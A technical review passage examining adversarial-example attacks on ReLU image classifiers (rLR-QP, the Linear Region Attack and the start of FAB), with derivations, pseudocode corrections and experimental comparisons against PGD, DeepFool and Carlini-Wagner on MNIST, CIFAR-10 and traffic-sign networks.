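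Later researchers found practical ways to move between regions for a related problem, maximising a trained network's output over a set of inputs. Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, fixed the state of every unit except those at zero and left the rest to a mixed-integer solver, which searches all the neighbouring regions together. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, continued slightly past each solution in the direction of the last step and solved a linear program in the region they reached. On random networks with 100 inputs and one layer of 500 units, their method completed an average of 80 local searches in an hour, compared with 4.4 for the mixed-integer version. They also tested it on 50 MNIST pictures with an $l_1$ limit of 5, and for 10% of them it found an adversarial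 example when Gurobi, a commercial solver, found none within the hour.

Both methods can stop at a local optimum, so both restart from new points. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the linear programs with plain gradient steps and random restarts, which gave better results on the largest networks.

### The starting perturbation and the home region

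rLR-QP starts from a perturbation found by DeepFool, which usually ends slightly past the decision boundary. A binary search then moves it back. The attack tests the midpoint between the original picture and DeepFool's result, keeps the half of the segment on which the decision changes, and repeats. The scores are continuous, so the original class and a rival must tie somewhere on the segment.

If DeepFool fails, the attack searches the segment between the picture and the origin, which is an all-black image. This works as long as the network assigns the black image to another class. In the experiments, rLR-QP returned a valid adversarial example for every test picture.

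The attack then solves the programs for the home region and keeps the result if it is shorter than the starting perturbation. The result is sometimes already the minimal adversarial perturbation. In the two-unit example, this step doesn't improve on the starting perturbation, because DeepFool and the home region both lead to $(0,4)$.

### Exploration and local search

Let $\delta$ be the best perturbation so far and $u$ its length. The attack also keeps a pool of $n_1 = 10$ perturbations, all initially copies of $\delta$. It then runs $n_4 = 3$ rounds, each with an exploration step and a local search step.

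In the exploration step, the attack draws $n_2 = 10$ random points around each of the ten adversarial examples in the pool. For each of these 100 points, it solves the programs for the region that contains the point. Call the shortest solution in that region $\delta_{temp}$. If it beats the best perturbation so far, it takes its place:

$$\text{if } \|\delta_{temp}\|_2 < u: \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta_{temp}, \quad u \leftarrow \|\delta_{temp}\|_2.$$

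If the new solution is shorter than both $1.5u$ and the longest perturbation in the pool, it also replaces that perturbation. The attack then draws another 100 points around the updated pool. It makes $n_3 = 5$ such passes in every round.

The 2018 pseudocode has an error in this update. It assigns $\delta \leftarrow \delta_0$, where $\delta_0$ is the solution from the home region, so an implementation that followed it literally would discard every improvement and revert to that solution. The assignment should be $\delta \leftarrow \delta_{temp}$, because Croce and Hein define $\delta$ in their text as the best adversarial input found so far. The pseudocode that Croce and colleagues published in 2019 has the correct assignment.

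The pool is meant to keep the attack from concentrating on one stretch of the boundary, but it admits fewer candidates than the factor of 1.5 suggests. A new member must be shorter than the longest current member, and all members start at the same length, so nothing longer than the starting perturbation ever gets in. The limit of $1.5u$ excludes additional candidates only after the best length has fallen below two thirds of its starting value. In the example, the pool would reject the intermediate solutions needed to cross the hump at $(1,4)$ in small steps, so the attack has to cross it in a single random draw.

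The local search step draws only ten points around the best perturbation and applies the same updates. Croce and Hein say it searches a smaller neighbourhood than the exploration step does, but in their pseudocode both steps use the same radius, which is $u$ in round one, $u/2$ in round two and $u/3$ in round three.

Counting the home region once, the attack examines at most

$$1 + (n_1 n_3 + 1)\, n_2 n_4 = 1 + (10 \cdot 5 + 1) \cdot 10 \cdot 3 = 1{,}531$$

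regions, and local search accounts for only 30 of them. The actual number can be lower, because several points may fall in the same region and the attack checks each region only once. With nine rival classes to check in each region, a search on MNIST can take up to 13,779 quadratic programs for one picture.

### How the attack draws its points

To draw a point from a ball, the attack picks a direction uniformly at random and then a distance uniformly between zero and the radius, so half of the points lie within half the radius. If it picked points uniformly from the ball's volume instead, that share would be $2^{-d}$ in $d$ dimensions. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit that is about $10^{-236}$, so practically every point would lie close to the surface. Even the attack's rule turned out to spread points too widely on MNIST, where Croce and colleagues got much better results in 2019 by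 drawing points closer to the current best.

The attack draws points and then looks up their regions, so it is more likely to select a region that fills more of the ball. Croce and Hein accepted this bias towards large regions because it lets a limited number of programs cover more of the input space. The bias also makes the attack less likely to find the nearest adversarial example when that example lies in a small region.

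In the two-unit example, the attack starts at $(0,4)$ with $u = 3$, and the region that contains the minimum begins at $z_1 = 1$. A random point has about a 20% chance of landing in that region. One such point is enough, because the quadratic program then returns the exact minimum. Ten points would all miss the region about one time in ten, but the 100 points of the first exploration pass would all miss it only about once in nine billion runs. With 784 pixels and thousands of units, the region containing the minimum may fill a far smaller share of the ball, and 1,531 random points may not be enough.

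### Comparison with exact minima

Croce and Hein first tested rLR-QP on the two small MNIST networks for which they had computed exact minima, using the same 50 pictures. One network had a single layer of 50 units, and the other had layers of 50 and 15. For each picture, they divided the length of each attack's perturbation by the exact minimum, so a ratio of 1 means the attack found a perturbation of minimal length. L-BFGS in the table is an older penalty method named after its optimiser.

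| Attack | 50 units: average ratio | 50 units: worst ratio | 50 + 15 units: average ratio | 50 + 15 units: worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rLR-QP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |

rLR-QP found the minimum for all 50 pictures on both networks. The other attacks were less consistent. L-BFGS came second on the larger network and last on the smaller one.

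The search took about 2 seconds per picture on the smaller network and less than half a second on the larger, whereas the exact method needed more than 1,000 seconds. Croce and Hein attributed the shorter time on the larger network partly to its smaller minimal perturbations, since the solver usually finishes sooner when the perturbation is smaller. They hadn't tuned the number of regions, so searching fewer might have given the same answers.

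This is strong evidence for very small networks. But 50 matches out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6% on similar pictures, and a budget that is enough for 65 units may not be enough for thousands.

### Eighteen larger networks

No exact minimum was available for larger networks, so Croce and Hein compared the attacks with one another. They used fully connected networks with 1, 5 or 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They trained 18 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training for each combination of depth and dataset. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German Traffic Sign (GTS), a collection of photographed road signs. In adversarial training, half of every batch consisted of pictures perturbed by an $l_2$ version of PGD with 100 iterations.

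They attacked the first 1,000 test pictures on networks with one hidden layer, 700 on those with five and 500 on those with ten. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with its designers' original settings and let it end in any rival class. rLR-QP searched all rival classes only on the networks with one hidden layer. On the deeper networks it searched only the class that its starting perturbation produced, which saves time but can miss a closer boundary with another class.

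The table gives the length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation divided by the length of rLR-QP's, averaged over the pictures. Values above 1 favour rLR-QP. "Share won" is the percentage of pictures for which rLR-QP found the shorter perturbation.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Ordinary training: average ratio | Share won | Adversarial training: average ratio | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.029 | 94.4% | 1.066 | 83.3% |
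| MNIST | 5 | 1.021 | 89.3% | 1.013 | 75.1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.989 | 47.8% | 0.997 | 67.7% |
| GTS | 1 | 1.064 | 91.0% | 1.065 | 94.5% |
| GTS | 5 | 1.034 | 79.7% | 1.036 | 80.1% |
| GTS | 10 | 1.023 | 76.6% | 1.016 | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.090 | 98.3% | 1.080 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1.082 | 96.0% | 1.065 | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.073 | 86.4% | 1.079 | 86.4% |

Croce and Hein claimed an improvement over the Carlini-Wagner attack in 17 of the 18 experiments, but the average ratio is above 1 in only 16. It is below 1 for both MNIST networks with ten hidden layers. They acknowledged that their attack was not an improvement on the network with ordinary training. They still counted the adversarially trained network as an improvement because the Carlini-Wagner attack found no adversarial example for 61 of the 500 pictures, and the average leaves those pictures out.

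On the adversarially trained network, rLR-QP found a shorter perturbation than the Carlini-Wagner attack for 67.7% of the pictures on which both succeeded, and for about 72% of all 500 pictures if Carlini-Wagner's failures count as losses. But rLR-QP tended to lose by more than it won by, and on one picture its perturbation was 3.7 times as long as Carlini-Wagner's. The figure of 17 is reasonable for an evaluator who cares about how often an attack wins, but the average length on pictures where both attacks succeeded supports only 16.

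The average ratio is also slightly biased toward rLR-QP. If the Carlini-Wagner perturbation is half as long as rLR-QP's on one picture and twice as long on another, the two attacks are even, but the ratios 0.5 and 2 average 1.25. An average as close to 1 as 1.013 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the share of pictures on which each attack found the shorter perturbation is a useful second check. By that measure, rLR-QP was clearly ahead on every network except the one Croce and Hein conceded.

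Results for individual pictures varied much more than the averages. On 8 of the 18 networks, the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was less than 60% as long as rLR-QP's for at least one picture, so rLR-QP was far from the minimum on that picture. On every network, the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was also at least 47% longer than rLR-QP's for at least one picture. Running both attacks and keeping the shorter perturbation would have given a better estimate of the minimum than either alone.

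On each dataset, rLR-QP did best on a smaller share of pictures with the ten-layer networks than with the one-layer networks. Deeper networks can have many more regions, so the same budget may cover less of the relevant space. But rLR-QP also searched only one rival class on the deeper networks, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

The margin over DeepFool was larger, with average ratios between 1.049 and 2.107. rLR-QP starts from DeepFool's result and only accepts improvements, so it could hardly do worse, but the size of the gap is still informative. On the adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, DeepFool's perturbations were on average more than twice as long as rLR-QP's, and DeepFool found no adversarial perturbation for 49 of the 1,000 pictures.

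### A longer search on 79 hard pictures

An experiment on the same MNIST network tested whether rLR-QP gets stuck. Croce and Hein selected the 79 pictures for which the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was less than 95% as long as rLR-QP's. They ran rLR-QP on these pictures again with the same settings, but started from its own previous result instead of DeepFool's and searched only the class of that result. They repeated this until they had run the attack seven times in total.

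| Run | Average ratio | Lowest ratio | Pictures won by rLR-QP, of 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.454 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.454 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.908 | 0.550 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.912 | 0.550 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.918 | 0.550 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.927 | 0.550 | 23 |
| 7 | 0.930 | 0.550 | 24 |

The attack had won 24 pictures by the end, so the first run had often stopped too early. Some large improvements came late. In the fifth run, the biggest gain on a single picture was 45.7%, which the first four runs had failed to find. A run without progress is therefore poor evidence that the attack has reached the minimum.

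On the other 55 pictures, rLR-QP hadn't beaten the Carlini-Wagner attack after as many as 10,717 region checks per picture. The lowest ratio stayed at 0.550 from the third run onwards, so for at least one picture four more runs apparently brought no improvement, although a perturbation little more than half as long as the one it had found existed.

Croce and Hein inferred that a longer run, with a larger $n_4$, can give better solutions. Their experiment supports restarts more directly than it supports a larger $n_4$. Each new run resets the sampling radius to $u$ and fills the pool with copies of the latest solution, whereas more rounds within one run would shrink the radius further, to $u/4$, $u/5$ and so on. If a better solution lies beyond a hump in the boundary, a wide search has a better chance of reaching it than a narrow one.

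### Limits of the experiments

All the networks were fully connected, and the largest had 10,240 hidden units. Croce and Hein formulated optimization problems for the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms but ran experiments only with $l_2$. They used PGD to train half of the 18 networks but didn't run it as a competing attack, and they left out FGSM, so the 2018 results don't compare rLR-QP with gradient-sign attacks. Croce and Hein also expected their attack to do well against defences that disrupt gradients, but they didn't test this.

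Croce and Hein gave running times only for the two small networks, so we can't tell how the attacks would compare on the larger ones with equal computing time. Their MATLAB code solved the quadratic programs with Gurobi on CPUs and ran nothing in parallel. They expected GPUs to make the search much faster and to allow an extension to convolutional networks.

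## The 2019 attack: scaling the search to convolutional networks

rLR-QP solved its quadratic programs on a CPU and stored every inequality of a linear region as a row of a matrix. For a convolutional network with hundreds of thousands of units, that matrix takes up gigabytes. In 2019, Croce and colleagues published a faster version, the Linear Region Attack (LRA), which runs on a GPU and never builds the matrix. Its basic step stayed the same: draw a point, find the point's linear region and look for the shortest adversarial perturbation that ends there. The way it draws the points and solves the programs is new.

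### Starting points from the training set

rLR-QP began with DeepFool's result. LRA doesn't depend on another attack. It ranks the rival classes by their scores at the original picture $x$ and takes the $M$ highest. For each of these classes, it finds the nearest training picture that the network correctly assigns to the class. A binary search between that picture and $x$ then gives a starting perturbation that ends at the decision boundary. The attack runs once from each of the $M$ starting points, and the shortest result counts.

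These starting points don't depend on gradients, so they are unaffected when a network's gradients cause DeepFool to fail. But the attacker needs the training images, which white-box access to a network doesn't necessarily include.

Croce and colleagues used 5 starting points on MNIST, 3 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on the traffic signs, which have 43 classes. The attack checked up to 500 regions from each starting point, or 400 on CIFAR-10. The maximum per picture was therefore 2,500 regions on MNIST, 1,200 on CIFAR-10 and 7,500 on the traffic signs, compared with 1,531 for rLR-QP. The attack no longer uses a pool of ten perturbations and relies on the separate starting points for variety.

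### Drawing points close to the best one so far

Let $\delta$ be the best perturbation so far and $u$ its $l_2$ length. LRA draws the next point $y$ by moving from $x+\delta$ in a direction $v$ over a distance $r$:

$$y = x + \delta + r\,v, \qquad v = \cos\theta\; e - \sin\theta\,\frac{\delta}{u}, \qquad r = u\,X^{\gamma}.$$

Here $e$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $\delta$, and $X$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The attack draws the angle $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and $\pi$, then flips its sign with probability $1-q$. The vector $-\delta/u$ points from the current best towards the original picture, so a positive $\theta$ moves $y$ towards the original and a negative one moves it away. All the main experiments use $q = 0.8$, so four out of five draws go towards the original.

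The angle matters at least as much as the sign. In 784 dimensions, a uniformly random direction is almost perpendicular to any given line, so typically only about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 4%, of a step runs along the line. Under the new rule this share is $|\sin\theta|$, with a median of 71%. By this formula, $q = 0.5$ differs from the uniform directions of the 2018 attack, although neither favours one side and Croce and colleagues equate the two.

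A point drawn on the far side can still lead to a shorter perturbation, because the drawn point only selects a region. The program then finds the point of that region nearest to $x$ that changes the decision. On a small set of pictures, $q = 0.8$ did slightly better than $q = 1$.

The exponent $\gamma$ keeps most steps short. With $\gamma = 6$, the median step is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, of the current perturbation's length, and with $\gamma = 9$ it is 0.2%, compared with 50% in the first round of the 2018 attack. Long steps still occur. With $\gamma = 6$, about a third of steps exceed 10% of the length and about 11% exceed 50%.

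Short steps make it harder to find a better solution that lies beyond a hump in the boundary. In the two-unit example, a search at $(0,4)$ can find the region with the minimum only if a draw lands beyond $z_1 = 1$. This happened in about 20% of draws under the 2018 rule, but happens in only about 5% with $\gamma = 6$. Over 500 draws, the difference has no practical effect in two dimensions, but it might with hundreds of pixels.

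Croce and colleagues varied both parameters on the MNIST network with ordinary training and tracked the median, mean and maximum length of the perturbations during the search. Values of $q$ from 0.6 to 1 and the 2018 directions all ended at nearly the same lengths. The exponent $\gamma$ had a clearer effect, with much worse results at 1, noticeably slower progress at 2, and similar performance for all values from 3 to 9. On the corresponding traffic-sign network, every value of $\gamma$ from 1 to 9 worked, and about 15 regions were enough to get very close to the final result.

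Many settings gave similar lengths, so the random draws apparently had little influence on the outcome. But both networks were trained normally, and the studies don't show whether the choice of $\gamma$ matters more on adversarially trained networks, where the attacks' results differed most.

### Solving the dual problem

For one region and one rival class, write all the linear inequalities as $Az \le b$, where $z$ is the perturbed picture. One row of $A$ requires the rival to score at least as high as the original class, and the other rows keep $z$ inside the polytope. LRA then has to solve

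$$\min_{z} \tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az \le b, \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

The usual way to derive the dual problem is to replace each constraint with a penalty. We give the inequalities $Az \le b$ the multipliers $\mu \ge 0$, the upper limits $z \le 1$ the multipliers $\alpha \ge 0$ and the lower limits $z \ge 0$ the multipliers $\beta \ge 0$:

$$\tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2 + \mu^T(Az-b) + \alpha^T(z-\mathbf 1) - \beta^T z.$$

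For fixed multipliers, this expression is smallest where its gradient in $z$ is zero, which gives $z = x - s$ with $s = A^T\mu + \alpha - \beta$. Substituting this back leaves a function of the multipliers alone:

$$q(\mu,\alpha,\beta) = -\tfrac12\|s\|_2^2 + s^T x - \mu^T b - \mathbf 1^T\alpha.$$

(This $q$ has nothing to do with the sampling parameter.) The dual problem is to make $q$ as large as possible. For any given $\mu$, the best multipliers for the box constraint have a closed form:

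$$\alpha = \max(0,\; x - A^T\mu - \mathbf 1), \qquad \beta = \max(0,\; A^T\mu - x).$$

With these values, $z$ is simply $x - A^T\mu$ with every pixel below 0 raised to 0 and every pixel above 1 lowered to 1. Only $\mu$ remains to be found, and the gradient of $q$ with respect to $\mu$ is $Az - b$, the amount by which $z$ violates each inequality. Each iteration of projected gradient ascent therefore raises the multipliers of violated inequalities, lowers the others and sets any negative result to zero:

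$$\mu \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \mu + \tfrac1L (Az-b)\right).$$

The attack computes the step size from $L$, the largest eigenvalue of $A^TA$, which it estimates by multiplying a vector by $A$ and then $A^T$ 20 times. The accelerated version also carries over part of the previous change in $\mu$, which usually speeds up convergence.

### Abandoning a region early

An attacker doesn't need the exact solution for a region that can't improve on the current best. For any permitted multipliers, $q$ is a lower bound on $\tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2$ for every $z$ that satisfies the constraints. As soon as

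$$q(\mu,\alpha,\beta) \ge \tfrac12 u^2,$$

no adversarial example for this rival class in the region can be closer than the current best, and the solver stops. This works even when the solver is far from the optimum.

The two-unit example shows how quickly it can happen. Suppose the search has already found the overall minimum, of length 1.698, so the threshold is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1.698^2 \approx 1.44$. It now checks the region where only unit 1 is on. After we divide the decision inequality by 4, the constraints are

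$$-z_1 \le -2, \qquad -z_1 \le -1, \qquad z_2 \le 0.$$

The solver starts with $\mu = 0$ and $z = x = (0,1)$, which violates the three inequalities by 2, 1 and 1. The largest eigenvalue of $A^TA$ is 2, so the first step gives $\mu = (1, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $z = (1.5, 0.5)$. This point isn't in the region, and it doesn't change the decision either. But the dual value there is

$$q = -\tfrac12(1.5^2+0.5^2) + 0.5 + 2.5 = 1.75,$$

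which exceeds 1.44. After a single step, the solver has proved that every adversarial example in the region is at least $\sqrt{2 \cdot 1.75} \approx 1.87$ away. (The nearest is at $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$.)

Croce and colleagues leave the factor of one half out of the original problem but derive a dual that includes it, and they describe the stopping rule as a comparison with the perturbation's length. An implementation that followed this wording literally would compare $q$ with $u$ instead of $u^2/2$. At $u = 3$, it would use a threshold of 3 instead of 4.5, so the solver could discard a region with a solution of length 2.8, whose value is 3.92. When $u$ is below 2, the same mistake makes the threshold too high, which only wastes time.

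### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

The solver needs only the products $Az$ and $A^T\mu$, not the individual entries of $A$. The rows of $A$ come from the Jacobians of the network's layers, so automatic differentiation can compute both products. It computes $Az$ by passing a vector forward through the network's linearised layers, and $A^T\mu$ by running the network at $y$ and then passing the multipliers backwards. At a convolutional layer, the forward product is a convolution and the backward product is a transposed convolution. The constants in $b$ come from the same operations, because the constant term of a layer's affine form is the layer's output at $y$ minus the Jacobian times $y$.

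This saves a great deal of memory. The largest network in the experiments had 2,883,593 units and took images with 3,072 values as input, so a full matrix would have about 8.9 billion entries and take 35 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while the vector $\mu$ takes about 12 megabytes. Croce and colleagues report that the solver needs little more memory than the network itself, so the attack works on almost any network that fits on the GPU.

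Gradient methods converge slowly if some rows of $A$ are much longer than others. Dividing every row by its length would fix this without changing the region, but computing each length takes a separate backward pass. The lengths within a layer tend to be similar and typically grow from lower to higher layers. The attack therefore samples ten rows per layer and divides every row in the layer by the sample's average length. It gives the decision inequality extra weight so that the solver satisfies it sooner.

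### Stopping after 500 iterations

The solver runs for about 500 iterations and usually stops before reaching the exact solution. The resulting $z$ may violate some constraints, so the attack checks whether the network's decision has changed there. If it hasn't, the attack moves $z$ slightly farther from $x$ in the same direction, as long as the perturbation stays shorter than the current best.

The attack replaces its current best result only if the network actually misclassifies the new one, so the solver's inaccuracy never produces a false adversarial example. But unlike rLR-QP, which used a commercial solver, the attack doesn't guarantee finding the shortest perturbation within each region, because its solver may run out of iterations first.

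Croce and colleagues judged this medium accuracy sufficient and estimated that the new scheme was more than 1,000 times faster than the old one. They compared their own GPU code with Gurobi on a CPU, so the speedup reflects both the better algorithm and the faster hardware. The solver handles only the $l_2$ norm, and the region programs for $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ would need their own fast solvers.

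### Nine networks on three datasets

The main experiments used three convolutional networks for each of three datasets, MNIST, German Traffic Sign and CIFAR-10. One network per dataset was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially against $l_2$ or $l_\infty$ perturbations. Croce and colleagues attacked the first 500 test images and computed each network's robust accuracy at five $l_2$ perturbation sizes.

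They gave the other attacks ample computation. PGD ran for 40 iterations from each of 10,000 random starting points, because a recent attack on one defence had succeeded only with that many restarts. The Carlini-Wagner attack used 40 search steps for its penalty constant and up to 100,000 iterations.

For each network and size, they measured how far each attack's robust accuracy was above the lowest that any attack achieved. The table gives the average gap and, in brackets, the largest gap, both in percentage points. Lower values are better.

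| Dataset | DeepFool | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31.4 (90.0) | 10.1 (50.4) | 16.8 (61.2) | 0.5 (5.0) |
| Traffic signs | 6.4 (11.4) | 2.4 (12.6) | 1.7 (4.2) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 (12.2) | 5.2 (20.4) | 0.4 (1.8) | 0.6 (1.4) |

With 500 pictures, one percentage point is five pictures, so the half-point differences are small. The very large gaps are all on MNIST, mostly on one network.

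### The $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues had trained this network against $l_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3 and released it as a public challenge. Based on PGD attacks, they reported that it also resisted $l_2$ perturbations and kept quite good accuracy even at a size of 4.5, which they thought large enough to confuse a person. The 2019 experiments gave the following robust accuracies for the network, which classifies 98.4% of unperturbed pictures correctly. The last column gives LRA's result for the network with ordinary training.

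| $l_2$ size | DeepFool | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | LRA | LRA, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% | 47.4% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% | 7.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.8% | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 3.0 | 84.8% | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

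At a perturbation size of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts left more than half of the 500 pictures correctly classified, the Carlini-Wagner attack left nearly two thirds, and LRA left 16. The $l_\infty$ training helped against $l_2$ perturbations, but far less than it appeared to under the older attacks.

The older attacks could even rank the robustness of networks in the wrong order. With $l_2$ perturbations of size 3.0, the Carlini-Wagner attack gave a robust accuracy of 46.8% for the $l_\infty$-trained network and 17.2% for the $l_2$-trained network, so an evaluator would have concluded that $l_\infty$ training protects better against $l_2$ perturbations than $l_2$ training does. LRA reversed the ranking, with robust accuracies of 0.0% and 11.2%.

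In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already called the network highly susceptible to $l_2$ perturbations. By taking the best result of 11 attacks for each image, they lowered its robust accuracy to 35% at perturbation size 1.5. LRA alone lowered it to 25.8%, with starting points in only five of the nine other classes.

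More computing time only partly helped the older attacks. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the Carlini-Wagner attack's slow progress on this network to near-zero gradients, which force it to take more iterations. But in the 2019 experiments, ten times as many iterations lowered robust accuracy at size 2.0 only from 65.2% to 64.4%. Restarts helped PGD much more, but at that size 10,000 of them still left a gap of 50 percentage points. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) likewise reports that gradient-free attacks succeeded on this kind of network where gradient-based ones failed, and compares the loss surface to a step function.

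LRA's results weren't minimal either. On the same network, Croce and Hein later reached 12.2% at size 1.5 with FAB, their successor to LRA that needs less computation. In the 2019 comparison, which didn't include FAB, LRA was at most 5 percentage points above the best attack. With FAB included, the largest gap was 13.6 points, on this same network.

The $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network also accounts for most of LRA's average advantage over the Carlini-Wagner attack. Croce and Hein compared both attacks on the same six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five sizes each. Robust accuracy averaged 37.0% under LRA and 45.1% under Carlini-Wagner. Without the $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network, the averages were 40.3% and 40.9%. An evaluator who used LRA would therefore gain little on most of these networks but would avoid a very large error on one, and it is hard to know beforehand which one that will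 be.

### Where the attacks were closer

On MNIST, PGD with 10,000 restarts did better than LRA on the $l_2$-trained network at the three largest perturbation sizes. At 2.5, it reached 36.6% compared with LRA's 41.6%, which is the 5-point gap in the summary table.

On the traffic signs, LRA gave the lowest robust accuracy in 11 of the 15 settings and tied with PGD in the other four. Its lead exceeded two percentage points in only two settings. The larger lead was on the $l_\infty$-trained network at size 1.25, where LRA reduced robust accuracy to 7.2% and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 11.4%.

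The CIFAR-10 networks were deeper, with eight convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and more than 375,000 units. On these networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better than LRA on average. For the $l_2$-trained network at size 1.25, Carlini-Wagner reached 11.4%, LRA 12.4% and PGD 30.2%. On the network with ordinary training, PGD did best at the smallest sizes. Croce and colleagues suggest that small adversarial perturbations are easier to find on these less robust networks, so even weaker attacks may come close to the minimum.

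### Networks with provable robustness

Some training methods make it possible to prove, for many images, that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the decision. A weak attack gives a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, which makes the proven lower bound look looser than it is, and an evaluator may blame the proof method for being too cautious.

Croce and colleagues tested eight such networks, four each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. Half were trained with MMR, which enlarges the linear regions around the training pictures, and half with a method by Wong and Kolter. The tests used larger $l_2$ perturbations than the $l_2$ networks had been trained for (on MNIST, for example, 1.0 to 3.0 instead of 0.3), because the existing bounds were already tight at the training sizes. Low robust accuracy at these larger sizes therefore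 doesn't contradict any proof.

LRA had the lowest result in 38 of the 40 settings and tied in one. In the remaining one, it left a single picture out of 500 correctly classified and PGD left none. The gaps were widest on MNIST networks trained for $l_\infty$ robustness:

| Network and $l_2$ size | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | LRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR with adversarial training, 1.5 | 42.8% | 64.2% | 25.0% |
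| MMR with adversarial training, 2.0 | 27.0% | 41.2% | 4.8% |
| Wong and Kolter, 1.5 | 60.0% | 83.4% | 47.8% |
| Wong and Kolter, 2.0 | 17.6% | 66.2% | 14.8% |

The overestimation thus extended beyond the network from the public challenge, but the worst cases were all $l_2$ attacks on MNIST networks trained against $l_\infty$ perturbations. On the provably trained CIFAR-10 networks, LRA's lead over the best other attack never exceeded 2.4 points.

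### A network with 2.88 million units

The largest test used two residual networks from the public CIFAR-10 challenge by Mądry and colleagues, one trained normally and the other with $l_\infty$ adversarial training. Each had about 280 times as many units as the largest network in the 2018 experiments.

The networks weren't piecewise affine as released, because they divided each image by the standard deviation of its pixels. Croce and colleagues replaced this divisor with a constant, 0.21, and reported that the change didn't affect the classifiers' performance. Adversarial examples for the modified networks are still not guaranteed to work on the originals.

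This experiment covered only 100 pictures. LRA started from five points per picture, and PGD had 1,000 restarts because 10,000 would have taken too long. LRA had the lower robust accuracy in five of the ten settings, PGD in three, and they tied in two. The difference was usually a single picture. The largest was three pictures, on the $l_\infty$-trained network at size 1.25, where LRA reduced robust accuracy to 12%, PGD to 15% and DeepFool to 37%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which had done best on the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, was left out because it gave no meaningful results with its default settings, so the experiment doesn't show how LRA would compare with a well-tuned version of it.

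The test demonstrates that the solver can handle a network of this size. It doesn't demonstrate an advantage over PGD there.

### What the search costs

Croce and colleagues timed the attacks on 500 pictures with a single GPU, using the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and 375,000 units.

| Attack | Total time | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | under 0.12 seconds |
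| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 18 hours for each size | 2.2 minutes for each size |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 55 hours | 6.6 minutes |
| LRA, 3 starting points | 150 hours | 18 minutes |

PGD would need about 90 hours for all five sizes, still well below LRA's 150. LRA's 18 minutes amount to roughly 0.9 seconds for each of up to 1,200 regions.

On this network, the extra time brought almost no improvement. LRA and the Carlini-Wagner attack were within 0.6 points of each other at every size, and the Carlini-Wagner attack was ahead at the three largest. It could also have run for much less time, since cutting its iterations from 100,000 to 10,000 worsened its results by less than 0.1 points on average across the three CIFAR-10 networks.

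An evaluator might also save time with LRA by searching fewer regions, since 15 were nearly enough on one traffic-sign network. But there is no equivalent measurement for the $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network, and the repeated runs of rLR-QP showed that large improvements can come late. There are also no running times for MNIST, where LRA made the biggest difference.

The computation LRA required limited its use on larger pictures. Croce and Hein left it out of their comparison of attacks on Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, because it hardly scaled to the 50-layer residual networks in that test.

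## FAB: following the boundary by linear approximation

Most of LRA's computation comes from the inequalities that keep a solution inside its linear region. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, drops these inequalities. It keeps the box constraint and the hyperplane on which the network's affine function gives a rival class the same score as the original class.

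Finding the nearest point on a hyperplane within a box takes far less computation than solving a region program. But that point may lie outside the linear region, where the hyperplane is no longer the decision boundary. FAB therefore uses the point as a guess, runs the network there, computes a new hyperplane and repeats. Unlike LRA, it doesn't find the exact minimum within each region or prove that a region contains no shorter adversarial perturbation. However, a single run can pass through many regions, and the attacker doesn't have to choose them.

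### One iteration

Let $x$ be the original picture and $x^{(i)}$ the current point. The first run starts at $x^{(0)} = x$. For each rival class $l$, the scores and gradients at $x^{(i)}$ define a hyperplane:

$$f_l(x^{(i)}) - f_c(x^{(i)}) + \langle w_l,\, z - x^{(i)} \rangle = 0, \qquad w_l = \nabla f_l(x^{(i)}) - \nabla f_c(x^{(i)}).$$

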